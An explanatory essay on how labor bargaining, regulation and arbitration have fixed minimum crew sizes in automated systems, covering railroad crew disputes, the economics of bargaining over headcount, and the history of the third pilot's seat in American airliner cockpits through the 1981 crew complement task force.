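# How labor bargaining has set the number of people kept in automated systems

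## How a required number of people gets decided

A staffing floor is the minimum number of people that a law, regulation or contract requires to be on hand while a machine works. Airliners, freight trains, merchant ships and nuclear reactors have all had staffing floors, and each floor became harder to agree on as automation took over part of the crew's work. The remaining people did less by hand and watched more, and it is hard to say how many people are needed to watch a task. The same question now applies to AI. Some laws and contracts require human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, check, override or stop an automated system, and someone has to decide how many people that takes.

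Pilots call the number and roles of the people who operate an aircraft from its cockpit the crew complement. Railroads call the number and roles of the people who run a train the crew consist. Critics who think a required minimum is too high call it featherbedding, a hostile term for work rules that keep more workers than the task needs. After four months of hearings and cockpit visits, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) found in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that each side had an economic interest and also wanted safe aircraft. This contradicted the critics' frequent suspicion that unions care only about jobs, and the unions' suspicion that employers care only about cost.

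### Where the number is fixed

The required number of people can be set when a system is designed. Before an American airline may fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify it, and the manufacturer must show that its proposed crew is sufficient for safe operation, given each member's workload. The evidence is a workload assessment, which tests whether that crew can do all its tasks in the time available, including when something fails. McLucas and colleagues reported that the only generally accepted method in 1981 was to lay the crew's tasks along a timeline and compare the result with an earlier aircraft. The certificate sets a minimum crew, and an airline may use a larger one.

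Regulators can also write an operating rule, which applies to the company running the machine and can vary with the trip. The 1981 task force saw no reason why a large jet should need more than two pilots, as long as airlines supplied relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours. A design certificate can't settle when relief crews are needed, because the same aircraft flies both long and short routes.

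A collective agreement, the contract between an employer and a union that sets pay, work rules and sometimes staffing, may require more workers than the regulator does. For example, the contract at the Wheeling & Lake Erie, a regional freight railroad, calls for at least one conductor and one brakeman on each train. The railroad may leave out the brakeman whenever it likes, but it must then pay the conductor an extra ten dollars for the shift.

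When the parties cannot agree, an arbitrator, a court or a legislature may decide for them. In August 1963 Congress required binding arbitration on whether diesel freight and yard locomotives needed firemen and how many people a train crew should have. Within three months the arbitrators set a procedure for cutting the firemen's jobs (National Mediation Board, 1964), but they returned the question of crew size to the individual railroads and their unions to negotiate.

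### The Railway Labor Act

The Railway Labor Act governs most American disputes over train and cockpit crews. Congress passed it in 1926 to keep labor disputes from stopping the trains, and extended it to airlines in 1936. Under the Act, a dispute over what an existing contract means is "minor," and either side can take it to a board whose decision binds both. A proposal to change the contract opens a "major" dispute, which is the usual route for an employer who wants a smaller crew.

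The side that wants the change serves a written notice, called a Section 6 notice, at least 30 days before the change is due to start. The two sides then negotiate directly. If they can't agree, either can call in the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, which assigns a mediator. Mediation has no time limit, and the agency alone decides when to end it, according to the National Mediation Board's *Mediation Overview & FAQ*. When it ends mediation, the agency urges both sides to accept arbitration, in which an outside person or panel makes a ruling that both sides must follow. If either side refuses, a 30-day cooling-off period begins.

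During those 30 days, the agency notifies the president if it expects a stoppage to cut some part of the country off from essential transportation. The president may then appoint an emergency board, which investigates and recommends nonbinding terms. The board has 30 days to report, and the parties must then wait another 30. The National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Board Overview* describes a longer process for commuter railroads, with up to two boards, the second of which chooses between the sides' final offers. Once the last waiting period ends, the union may strike and the employer may lock workers out or impose its own terms.

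Congress can still step in, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1917. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (2022), Congress added 60 days to the cooling-off period in a dispute at the Maine Central Railroad, imposed the emergency board's recommendations by law at the Chicago and North Western, and ordered binding arbitration elsewhere. In 2022, when members of several rail unions voted down a national freight contract, Congress and President Biden intervened before a strike began, according to Fortune (2024). Some disputes do end in strikes. New Jersey Transit's engineers stopped work in May 2025, and their chairman told reporters that wages were the only real issue, according to Fortune's *New Jersey Transit train engineers reach deal to end strike* (2025). But the mediation agency reports that 97 percent of its cases since its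 founding were settled without any interruption of service.

The Act affects staffing numbers mainly by delaying changes to them. Contracts under it do not expire, and the old terms stay in force through negotiation, mediation and cooling-off. A railroad that wants to drop a crew member must therefore keep paying for that person until the process ends, and it has no deadline.

The Wheeling & Lake Erie dispute shows how long bargaining over crew size can last. As Judge Stranch recounted in *Wheeling & Lake Erie Ry. v. Bhd. of Locomotive Eng'rs* (2015), the railroad served notice in October 2003 that it wanted to delete the crew clause, which required a union conductor on every train. The union refused, and the contract ratified in 2008 kept the clause. The railroad served a second notice in March 2012. Mediation followed, and the union asked for arbitration, which the railroad rejected as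 premature. Managers had run trains on occasion since at least 2010, and they did so again in September 2013, while mediation was still open. One drove a train 23 miles while four rested union employees were available; the railroad said it needed those four for trains later in the day. The union struck, and a district court stopped the strike, reasoning that the dispute was minor because the railroad's reading of the contract was at least arguable. In April 2015 the appeals court held that the dispute was major and threw out the injunction.

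Since 2008 the union had maintained that no train could run safely with fewer than two people. The judges had to decide what the contract left open to argument, not whether this claim was true.

The parties did not reach new contracts until January 2019. The seven-year contracts gave raises of 65.4 percent to engineers and 62.9 percent to conductors, according to Progressive Railroading's *BLET members OK new contracts with Wheeling & Lake Erie* (2019). On November 11, 2026, 140 engineers and conductors walked out over managers working as conductors, as Joyce (2026) announced for the union in *Strike called today at one of the nation’s largest regional railroads*. The strike lasted nine hours. Management agreed in writing to stop using supervisors as conductors, to pay those who had lost assignments and to discipline no one, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Wheeling & Lake Erie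 railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (2026), a partisan source that gives specific terms.

### Why unions bargain over headcount

Most unions negotiate pay but do not bargain directly over the number of jobs, and employers keep wide discretion over how many people to employ when demand changes. Hall and Lilien described this pattern in *Efficient Wage Bargains Under Uncertain Supply and Demand* (1979). *Wage bargaining and employment* (McDonald and Solow, 1981, reprinted 1992) gives the standard economic explanation of why a union and an employer might both do better by settling pay and employment together.

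A simple version ignores workers' dislike of risk. Suppose a company employs L workers at wage w and earns revenue R(L), so its profit is R(L) − wL. Workers without a job there earn b elsewhere, so the union's gain from the contract is (w − b)L. If the contract fixes only the wage, the company hires until the last worker adds as much revenue as he or she is paid, where R′(L) = w. Hiring one more worker would then reduce profit by almost nothing and be worth w − b to the union, so both sides can gain from a slightly lower wage and a few more jobs. Such trades remain possible until R′(L) = b, when the last worker adds only as much revenue as he or she could earn elsewhere.

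For example, suppose the value of an additional worker starts at $100,000 a year and falls by $1,000 with each person hired, and workers could earn $40,000 elsewhere. At a wage of $60,000, the company chooses 40 workers. Its profit is $800,000, and the workers together earn $800,000 more than they would elsewhere. If the two sides instead agree on 60 workers at $55,000, the company's profit and the workers' combined gain each rise to $900,000.

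At $55,000, the company would choose to employ 45 people, not 60, so the deal holds only if the contract also sets the headcount. The equal split in this example is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. McDonald and Solow applied this solution to wages and employment together, and *Wage bargaining and employment revisited* (Haake, 2022) notes that it then became the usual choice among labor economists.

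Contracts usually set a crew size, such as two people per train or three per cockpit, rather than a total number of jobs. McDonald and Solow conjectured that bargaining over crew size would lead to nearly the same result as bargaining over total jobs, but *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark 1990) showed that in general it does not. A rule about people per train, for example, still lets the railroad run fewer or longer trains.

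Unions value these rules, and employers resist them, because they keep the headcount above what the company would choose. Automation widens this gap. When a machine takes over part of a crew member's work, the job is worth less to the company, but the contract keeps it in place, so the company gains more each year from getting rid of the rule.

That is also why employers sometimes pay to remove a required position. Suppose a position costs $100,000 a year and its holder could earn $70,000 elsewhere. Dropping it saves the company $100,000 and costs the worker $30,000, so any yearly payment between $30,000 and $100,000 leaves both better off. A company can also offer attrition protection, under which a job disappears only as its current holders retire, leave or move to other work. The Wheeling & Lake Erie's ten-dollar allowance works as a very small buyout of the brakeman. A union can also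 keep its work rules and take the raise on offer. In December 2025, 70 percent of voting engineers approved a contract with ten freight railroads. The Washington Times (2025) reported wage increases of 18.8 percent over five years and quoted the union's president as saying that the contract "protects our work rules."

Passengers and people who live beside the track take no part in these trades, but they have a stake in whether the extra person prevents accidents.

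### What an extra person is worth in safety

Counting safety alone, an extra person pays for himself or herself when

accident probability per trip × share of accidents prevented × loss per accident > cost of that person per trip.

The probability here is the probability of an accident without the extra person. The table gives the benefit per trip at two accident rates, using an illustrative loss of $1.5 billion per accident, counting deaths, damage and lost business. The main figures are based on the assumption that the extra person would prevent 10 percent of accidents, with a more generous assumption of 25 percent for comparison.

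| Accidents per million trips | Benefit if 10% prevented | Benefit if 25% prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $30 | $75 |
| 5 | $750 | $1,875 |

If the person costs $300 a trip, the position is well worth the money on the more dangerous machine but poor value on the safer one. At 0.2 accidents per million trips, the extra person would have to prevent every accident to break even. The safety case for a larger crew therefore weakens as the machine improves, even if the crew is as skilled as ever.

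The difficulty is that nobody knows the share prevented. The obvious way to find out is to compare trips made with the larger crew and trips made with the smaller one, and on a safe machine the comparison needs an enormous number of trips. Suppose that the true rates are 0.2 accidents per million trips with the smaller crew and 0.15 with the larger, a difference of 25 percent. Statisticians usually ask for a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time (the significance level) and finds a real difference 80 percent of the time (the power). The trips needed in each group are then roughly

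n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two accident rates and 7.85 is the constant that goes with those two standards. The answer is about 1.1 billion trips in each group, enough to produce some 220 accidents in one and 165 in the other. If the extra person prevents 10 percent of accidents and not 25, each group needs about 7.5 billion. At 5 accidents per million trips, 44 million would be enough to find the 25 percent difference.

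The 1981 task force ran into this problem with real aircraft. By then American jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years. At the accident rates of the time, a comparison of two groups of 19 million departures could reliably detect a difference only if one crew size had cut crew-related accidents by more than half. For 1971–1980, McLucas and colleagues found 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures with two-person crews and 1.73 with three. Per million flight hours, the order reversed, with 1.58 for two-person crews and 0.96 for three, because the three-person aircraft flew longer trips. The accident files did not help either, because none of the investigations had considered crew size as a cause.

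The comparison also depended on a judgment about which accidents to count. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after it removed accidents that the crew could not have influenced. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria again, it removed 50 more, and the advantage disappeared. The task force called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe. With evidence this thin, much depends on which side has to prove its case. Someone who thought that airlines should have to prove a smaller crew safe before using it could have kept the third person based on the same figures.

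### Four questions for each case

Since accident counts rarely settle the matter, the way to learn what did settle it is to look at how each number came about. Four questions do most of the work:

- Who fixed the number? A certifying engineer has to justify it by workload, whereas a negotiator only has to get it accepted.
- What evidence did they have, and would it have been strong enough to change their minds?
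- What did the parties trade for it? A pay raise or a promise of no layoffs in the same settlement suggests that the number had a price.
- Did employers using the same machine end up with different numbers? Some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with two people in the cockpit and others with three, and unless their routes differed a good deal, the aircraft alone cannot explain that.

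## The third seat in the airliner cockpit, 1948 to 1979

In April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American air safety rules, required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Until then two pilots had flown most domestic flights. For the next three decades pilots, engineers and airlines fought over who should sit in the third seat, and later over whether to keep a third crew member at all.

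Two histories cover most of these events, and each comes from an interested party. The FAA (1981) published *How Many Pilots?*, by its historian Nick Komons, in two parts in its staff magazine just after a fight over its approval of a two-pilot jet. George Hopkins's *Flying the Line* is the pilots' union's own history, though it describes the union's internal quarrels frankly.

### A rule based on weight

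The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, wanted the rule. Four-engine airliners had entered domestic service after the Second World War, and the pilots said two people could not manage the new cockpits. They counted 188 instruments, levers and switches that needed attention in the two-engine DC-3, 343 in the four-engine DC-4 and 445 in the DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had assigned 395 of them to a flight engineer with his own panel and seat, which left 234 for the pilots.

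After a run of fatal crashes in the first half of 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and on its advice the Civil Aeronautics Board held hearings that October. Pilots and flight engineers argued for a third crew member, saying that heavier traffic, constant radio work and harder navigation tired pilots and made accidents likelier. The airlines replied that engineers had once been useful for repairs at remote airfields and for managing engine power and fuel, but that domestic flights no longer needed them for these tasks. McLucas and colleagues recorded that Lockheed was the only manufacturer in favor of a third crew member, and that the only airlines in favor were Eastern and TWA, which had both committed to Lockheed's Constellation. Hopkins attributes Lockheed's position to competition, because the Constellation could not fly without an engineer and a rival of the same size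 with a crew of two would have been cheaper to run.

The rule was poorly matched to the accidents. According to Komons, the lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes, directly or indirectly. The DC-4 had been involved in most of them, but at 73,000 pounds it was too light for the automatic requirement. Komons thought that the Board had probably set the threshold there to limit the cost to airlines. Of the three types above it, the Constellation already carried an engineer and the Boeing 377 had not yet entered service, so the rule added a person to a working two-person crew only on the DC-6.

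Weight was a poor stand-in for workload because a crew's workload depends on how the cockpit is designed. By the pilots' own count, the two pilots of a DC-4 had 109 more items to attend to than those of the heavier Constellation. Counting items is also crude, since it treats a throttle the same as a switch that someone touches once a flight, but it is at least based on the crew's job. Weight had the advantage that nobody could argue about the figure. The government had already used it in a 1931 rule that required a copilot on airliners of 15,000 pounds or more.

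American Airlines asked the Board to exempt the DC-6, which had no engineer's station. The engineer would have to ride on a folding seat in the middle of the cockpit, and American said he would have "nothing whatever" to do. In October 1948 the Board reaffirmed the rule. Its stated purpose was to relieve pilots of "burdensome mechanical duties" when they were flying on instruments or following complicated traffic instructions. An engineer on the folding seat could not do this because he could not reach the controls. The Board answered that he would still be an extra pair of eyes. That may have been true, but it was a different argument from workload, and it would have applied equally to the DC-4.

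On aircraft that did have work for the engineer, he mostly monitored equipment. At Eastern, he watched the gauges for early signs of trouble in the engines and other systems, told the captain about any fault, and reported it to mechanics on the ground, who repaired it.

### Pilots against flight engineers

The Board let the airlines decide whether the engineer should be a pilot or a mechanic. Eight airlines chose mechanics, four chose pilots and United used both. Delta chose pilots partly because its managers foresaw that a mechanic, who could never become a captain, would watch younger men rise past him, and that two unions in one cockpit would quarrel.

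Pilots and flight engineers quarreled at the airlines that hired mechanics as engineers. The pilots' union refused to admit flight engineers, so most of them joined the Flight Engineers' International Association. A pilot recalled that at one airline someone drew chalk lines on the cockpit floor to mark each man's area. In 1955 United decided to hire only engineers who were also qualified pilots. The engineers struck for 51 days, and United broke the strike by replacing them with pilots.

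Jets made the quarrel worse. One Boeing 707 or Douglas DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s, with no more pilots than any one of them needed, and pilots feared layoffs. In 1956 their union resolved that a qualified pilot must occupy every crew seat on a jet or turboprop. The union defended this on safety grounds, and reserving the third seat for pilots would also reduce layoffs.

The two unions' demands conflicted at Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers. The engineers wanted the airline to require a mechanic's license for the third seat, and to keep the seat even if the government dropped its rule. The pilots wanted only pilots in it. Each side said its members would refuse to fly, at least on the new jets, if the other won. A presidential emergency board sat for 27 days in early 1958 to hear both disputes, and sided with the pilots in its *Report to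 the President by the Emergency Board* (1958).

The 1948 rule had fixed the number of seats at three, so the board asked what kind of person would be most useful in the third. On propeller aircraft, it found no difference in safety between airlines that used pilots as engineers and airlines that used mechanics. No duty in Eastern's job description for engineers required a mechanic's license. Jets would leave the engineer even less to do, since they had no propellers or cowl flaps to manage and most of their systems had automatic backups. If one of the four generators failed, for example, the other three would carry the load. The pilots would have more to do at higher speeds and in busier skies. The board concluded that the third person should be able to take over some of the flying and, in an emergency, land the aircraft.

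This workload argument was reasoned, but it was a forecast, because no American airline had yet flown a jet with passengers. The board relied on the principle that too much caution was wiser than too little. The engineers could also have doubted the board's neutrality. Hopkins reports that its chairman, the arbitrator David Cole, had helped the pilots' union in 1955, when the Teamsters tried to have the American Federation of Labor expel the union for raiding the engineers' jobs.

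The board departed from its own reasoning where jobs were at stake. It admitted that this reasoning should perhaps have covered turboprops as well as jets, but it exempted turboprops, partly to calm the engineers' fears. The exemption kept positions for 170 engineers on the 40 turboprops that Eastern was about to receive. For engineers who could not qualify fully as pilots, the board recommended enough training to fly and land the jet in an emergency. It said it would have asked for fully qualified pilots if not for the history of the past ten years. Eastern was to pay for the training, and engineers who moved to pilot jobs would keep their seniority for a time in case of layoffs.

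The recommendation was not binding. American Airlines had already promised the engineer's seat on its jets to mechanics, and its pilots would not accept that. They went on strike just before a holiday, grounding 195 aircraft at an airline that carried 24,000 passengers a day, and Time's *Flights Canceled* listed the third seat among the main issues. American eventually signed contracts that satisfied both unions, and its jets flew with three pilots and an engineer. Other airlines that employed mechanics did the same to avoid strikes. The fourth person sat in an observer's seat on full pay with no real duties, and people in the industry called him the "featherbird." No regulator had required a fourth crew member and no workload study had recommended one; the airlines added him because either union could ground their flights.

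In 1961 the National Mediation Board ruled for the pilots in a dispute over the third seat at one airline. The engineers feared the same result elsewhere, and labor actions at other airlines followed. President Kennedy then appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger to seek a settlement. Meanwhile, the pilots' union undercut the engineers by crossing their picket lines and taking their seats. After nearly six years the airlines had returned to crews of three, and the pilots' union controlled the third seat at all but four of them.

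### From weight to workload

In April 1965 the FAA, which had taken over the safety rules, stopped using 80,000 pounds as the threshold for requiring a flight engineer. A study of jet cockpits had concluded the year before that the minimum crew should depend on how complex the aircraft was to operate and the workload that created. In the second part of his history, Komons explained the change by saying that weight had always been a bad measure and that automation now let designers remove most of the engineer's duties or hand them safely to the pilots. Two manufacturers had already asked the FAA to approve small jets with two-pilot cockpits.

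The weight rule may also have begun to influence aircraft design. Hopkins found a Douglas company newsletter that gave the weight of the first DC-9, a two-engine jet, as 78,500 pounds. By the time Delta received its first one, the figure was well over 80,000. He suspected that Douglas had kept the early figure low to avoid the rule, but could not prove it.

The new rule applied to each aircraft type separately. It names six basic functions that the crew must be able to carry out: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It then lists ten things that affect how hard those functions are:

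- how easily the crew can reach and use the controls
- how easily they can see the instruments and warnings, and how clearly a warning points to the right response
- how many procedures there are, and how urgent and complex they are
- how much concentrated mental and physical effort the crew must make, and for how long, both in normal flight and when something fails
- how closely they must monitor the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and other systems on the way
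- whether any task takes a crew member away from his or her station
- how far the systems isolate a failure or switch to a backup automatically
- how much work communication and navigation require
- whether one emergency could lead to others
- what happens if a crew member becomes incapacitated

The evaluators must also consider the kind of flying the aircraft will be approved for, such as flight on instruments. The list was a far better guide than weight, because a manufacturer could get credit for simplifying a cockpit. But it has no scores or passing mark, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same cockpit.

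The FAA approved the DC-9 and the British BAC-111 for two pilots in 1965 without much controversy. Delta's pilots had agreed to a two-person DC-9 crew in April 1964, a year before the weight rule ended, after their own committee evaluated the aircraft. When the committee's chairman polled the 75 pilots flying it after a year of service, only two wanted a third crew member. These pilots knew the aircraft, but McLucas and colleagues later noticed that pilots tend to trust whichever crew size they are used to.

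### The Boeing 737, airline by airline

The FAA certified the two-engine Boeing 737 for two pilots in December 1967. The pilots' union had already amended its constitution in November 1966 to require three pilots on all future jets, except stretched versions of two-engine jets that already had approval. The exception protected the DC-9 agreements but did not cover the 737, a similar aircraft that came two years after the DC-9.

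United Airlines pilots had the most to lose. United planned to replace three-person Boeing 727s with 737s on many routes, and flying the 737s with two-person crews would have led to large layoffs among junior pilots. Komons cited an estimate from about 1980 that a third pilot could cost an airline $200,000 a year per jet, partly because keeping one aircraft busy takes four crews.

The 737 had no station for a third pilot, so he sat on the folding seat in the center. Because an FAA inspector could claim that seat on any flight without notice, the airline could not give the third pilot any duty that the flight depended on. The union kept pressing airlines to find him "meaningful duties," and Komons quoted a pilot who called the third pilot's job the least productive on the aircraft.

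The airlines ended up with different numbers:

| Airline | Year | People in the 737 cockpit | How the number was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 1970 | 3 | Arbitration, for one contract term |
| Aloha | 1971 | 2 | Arbitration |
| Wien Air Alaska | 1973 | 3 | Arbitration |
| Frontier | 1976 | 2 | Contract |
| Wien Air Alaska | 1979 | 2 | Settlement proposed by an emergency board |

United took part in a long evaluation of the 737 between 1968 and 1970. In 1970 an arbitration panel required three pilots for the length of the next union contract. According to McLucas and colleagues, the arbitrators found that two pilots should eventually be able to fly the aircraft, but that a third would contribute to safety while it was new. This reasoning supported a temporary third pilot, since crews make more mistakes with an unfamiliar aircraft and its faults are still being discovered. But it gave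 no date or test for when the introductory period would end, so the third pilot stayed until the position was bargained away. Although the ruling applied only to United, it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to accept three pilots as well.

In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines, which flew between the Hawaiian islands, to use two pilots on its 737s, citing the light traffic and fair weather there. He endorsed three pilots for other 737 operations in the United States.

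**Wien.** In 1973 another arbitrator decided that Wien's flying conditions in Alaska were closer to United's than to Aloha's in the two earlier cases, and he ruled for a cockpit crew of three.

Piedmont and Frontier paid their pilots to accept two-pilot crews. Piedmont's pilots had agreed to a crew of two in a side letter to their 1967 contract, which the union's president at first refused to approve. Piedmont still carried a third pilot for a time, and Komons reported that the airline eliminated the position by offering higher pay and shorter working hours. Frontier copied the tactic, and its pilots gave up the third seat in their 1976 contract. The union punished the Frontier pilots by taking control of their local organization. Gerald Goss, a Frontier captain, had drafted the 1968 version of the policy they broke.

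### The strike at Wien

Wien's managers also tried to get the pilots to give up the third seat by offering to buy a small local airline and make the third pilots, who sat on a folding seat, captains on its Twin Otters. The pilots refused, and in 1977 the company decided to cut the crew to two anyway.

By then the pilots' grievance went beyond the third seat itself. Wien fired and rehired the pilots who held it on each anniversary of their hiring, which kept them on probation and at the bottom of the seniority list. According to Hopkins, some spent five years this way. The pilots struck in May 1977. Since 1974 the union had promised full strike benefits to any group that walked out over the 737's crew. Wien hired replacements and kept flying most of its routes.

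The strike lasted 21 months. Emergency boards are usually appointed when a strike threatens essential transportation, and the mediation agency did not think this one did. Alaska's members of Congress disagreed, and in October 1978 Congress ordered the president to appoint a board as part of the Airline Deregulation Act. It was the first time Congress had ordered an airline emergency board after a strike had begun. The Presidential Emergency Board's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board No. 95-504* (1979) records more than 1,700 pages of hearings, after which the board declined to decide how many pilots the 737 needed. It said it had too little time and would not question the arbitrators who had already studied the matter. It urged "a practical compromise" of two pilots, on condition that both sides accept the whole package without changes.

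The board's package was generous to the pilots. It would guarantee a captain with 12 years' service $5,050 a month from March 1979, rising 7 percent a year to $6,187 in 1982. Pilots who retired at 60 with 20 years' service would receive a pension of at least $21,000 a year. Strikers would return to their jobs ahead of the replacements, with retraining and with seniority dating from when Wien first hired them. The practice of firing and rehiring would end. In return, Wien could fly the 737 with a two-person crew. The board also recommended a low-interest federal loan for the company and federal benefits for replacement pilots who lost their jobs, so taxpayers would cover part of the cost.

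Both sides accepted the board's terms in February 1979. The strikers had been out for almost two years while other people did their jobs, and much of what they won was the return of those jobs, so the terms as a whole do not measure the value of one pilot's seat. But the board presented crew size as one term in a settlement about pay, pensions and seniority, and it said explicitly that it was not ruling on safety.

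### Whether routes explain the numbers

Routes and weather can justify different crews for the same aircraft. A third person helps most when the pilots are busy with bad weather or heavy traffic, and looking out for other aircraft matters more near a crowded airport than between two Hawaiian islands. In the Aloha and Wien rulings, each arbitrator gave this as his reason.

Operating conditions do not explain why the number of pilots later changed at airlines whose routes had stayed much the same. Alaska's weather was no better in 1979 than in 1973, when an arbitrator had found it a reason for three pilots. Frontier went from three pilots to two in a contract negotiation. The most charitable explanation is that airlines had gained experience with the 737. If the third pilot was there for the aircraft's early years, as the United arbitrators had said, an airline could reasonably drop him by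 1976. By that reasoning, United should have been among the first to do so, because it had been among the first to fly the 737, but it kept the third pilot until 1981.

The DC-9's two-pilot crew is even harder to explain by routes. Delta flew the plane with two pilots through the busy skies of the eastern United States, and the union's policy allowed this, although a rule based on traffic and weather would have covered both aircraft.

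In the late 1970s a union committee under John LeRoy, a United pilot, reviewed the FAA's accident and incident reports and concluded that crews of three were safer. Delta's pilots were furious. The presidential task force of 1981 found that the accident records could not show whether crews of two or three were safer, so the committee's result probably depended partly on which reports it counted and how.

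Some people inside the union doubted that the demand for a third pilot had ever been only about safety. J. J. O'Donnell, the union's president from 1971, told Hopkins that Bill Arsenault, the leader of United's pilots, had meant to bargain the job away for the best terms he could get: "He was going to sell the third man off the B-737." The plan failed, O'Donnell said, because Arsenault had convinced his members that the third pilot was necessary for safety, and they would not give up the job. The two men were rivals, and O'Donnell expected Arsenault to deny the story. Still, the record makes it plausible that a demand can begin as a bargaining position and become a sincere belief among the people who have to defend it.

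After the Wien settlement, United and Western were the only American airlines still flying the 737 with a cockpit crew of three. The emergency board had limited its compromise to Wien. For future aircraft, it advised the industry to concentrate first on certification, using proper methods, so that the crew question could be dealt with before bargaining. McDonnell Douglas was already selling a larger DC-9 designed for two pilots.

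## The 1981 ruling for two pilots

McDonnell Douglas began taking orders for the larger DC-9, the DC-9-80 or Super 80, in October 1977. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) had exempted stretched versions of earlier two-pilot jets from its demand for three pilots. In May 1974 the union's executive board decided that the DC-9-50, 29 feet longer than the first model, did not count as a stretched DC-9. DC-9 pilots led the union's board of directors to reverse that decision in November, but the directors also voted that every jet certified after January 1, 1975, must carry three pilots, stretched or not. Komons, in the second part of his history in FAA World (1981), traced the crisis over the Super 80 to this vote.

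Airlines wanted the Super 80 because it was 40 percent more fuel-efficient than the Boeing 727, the most common American jetliner, and the price of jet fuel rose 55 percent between 1979 and 1980. A third pilot would have reduced the saving.

### The certificate and the threatened walkout

Douglas applied in August 1977 to add the new model to the DC-9's existing certificate. According to McLucas and colleagues, the FAA counted ten cockpit changes that reduced the pilots' work. Nine removed a task. The tenth combined the autopilot, the automatic throttle and two other systems into one digital flight guidance system with two computers, either of which could run the system alone. Douglas thought that two other changes added slightly to the workload.

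The FAA and Douglas then flew the aircraft as if it were in airline service. Each crew flew three days in a row through busy airspace, by day and by night, with longer duty hours and more landings than most airlines scheduled. The crews dealt with equipment failures, late changes of approach and a simulated collapse of one pilot, while cameras and recorders taped the cockpit. Afterward the pilots rated their workload, and all the evaluators agreed that two people could fly the aircraft safely. In August 1980 the FAA certified it for a minimum crew of two.

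ALPA had asked to take part in the process. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, accused the FAA of making "back room deals" with manufacturers. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, answered that an open process would reveal the manufacturers' confidential data to their competitors. Pilots picketed the White House in October 1980. At the union's board meeting that year, United's pilots walked out and threatened to leave the union over crew size. The board authorized a one-day national stoppage, which the union set for March 2, 1981.

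O'Donnell never meant the stoppage to happen, according to Hopkins's *Flying the Line Vol 2*. In 1972 the union had called a one-day shutdown to protest hijackings, but most pilots flew anyway after the airlines went to court. O'Donnell thought a repeat would be "an absolute catastrophe." He spent millions of dollars convincing members they were about to walk out, because the incoming Reagan administration would not believe the threat unless the members did. He had also worked quietly for Reagan's campaign and understood that he would get an inquiry into crew size in return. O'Donnell gave this account in 1991, and because he had called off the stoppage, he had some reason to remember it as a bluff.

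On February 20, after meeting O'Donnell, Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis announced that the president would appoint a task force. He said O'Donnell had promised that the union would abide by the task force's findings. Reagan named the three members on March 5 and gave them 120 days. The FAA would normally have handled the question, but it then had neither an administrator nor a deputy. John McLucas, the chairman, had once run the FAA. Fred Drinkwater was in charge of aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general.

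This panel was not set up under the Railway Labor Act, although Hopkins calls it an emergency board. The president asked it to judge the certification of an aircraft, not the terms of a contract. Its answer had force in bargaining only because of O'Donnell's promise.

### The arguments for three and for two

ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, not that two were unsafe, because of what can happen on a bad flight. The airline calls the crew on the radio, noise rules require awkward maneuvers near the ground, and the cabin crew report trouble with a passenger. When several of these things happen at once, the union said, two pilots become overloaded and can no longer fly to the highest standard. Automation gave less relief than the manufacturers promised, since it failed more often than they admitted. FAA rules also let airlines dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of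 order, so a crew could be flying without the automation that had justified removing the third person.

Traffic was the union's other main concern. Pilots had a legal duty to look out for other aircraft whenever the weather allowed, and ALPA argued that air traffic control was not keeping up with the growth in air traffic. A third person could look outside while the pilots were busy, and could help if one of them collapsed. O'Donnell pointed out that manufacturers make aircraft safe by duplicating the important systems, and he saw no reason to treat the crew differently. The union accepted that a third person might become unnecessary if conditions improved.

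The manufacturers, the airlines and many pilots pointed to the safety record of two-person jets, which made 42 percent of scheduled departures in 1980, a year in which American scheduled airlines had no fatal accidents. They argued that reliable automatic systems had taken over the third person's work, and that someone with little to do gets bored, chats and distracts the pilots. They also argued that two people check each other more closely than three do, and proposed to deal with distractions by keeping them out of the cockpit.

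They also used the argument about illness against three-person crews. If a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot would have to leave his seat to restrain him and set the switches on the engineer's panel, and could not watch that panel after sitting down again. In a cockpit built for two, the remaining pilot could reach all the controls.

The Allied Pilots Association, which represented the pilots of American Airlines, took a position between ALPA and the manufacturers. It told the task force that the question was whether two people in their new cockpit could perform at least as well as a larger crew, rather than whether three is better than two. Regulators call this standard an equivalent level of safety, meaning that a new arrangement has to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Neither side had offered enough to meet it, because it was not sufficient for ALPA to show that a third person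 sometimes helps or for the manufacturers to show that two people can cope.

### The accident studies

Each side had to choose which accidents to count, which aircraft to put in each group, and whether to calculate accident rates per flight or per hour. These choices produced most of the disagreement.

Boeing examined jet accidents worldwide from 1959 to 1980. For the years from 1968 on, it found that aircraft with two-person crews had significantly lower rates of accidents overall, accidents that destroyed the aircraft, and fatal accidents. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines, which still flew its 737s with three-person crews, objected to how Boeing had identified accidents caused by crews. He used the official findings of the National Transportation Safety Board and reported the opposite result.

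ALPA reasonably complained that Boeing had put wide-body jets, which had more accidents, in the three-person group, a choice that helped Boeing's case. But the union helped its own case by putting several propeller-driven airliners in the two-person group for its comparison. Their crews had significantly more accidents than the crews of two-person jets.

The task force accepted Boeing's data as accurate but not its conclusion. In many of the accidents involving crew error, only the pilot at the controls would have had time to act. The task force also found mistakes in the FAA's own study, which had favored two-person crews.

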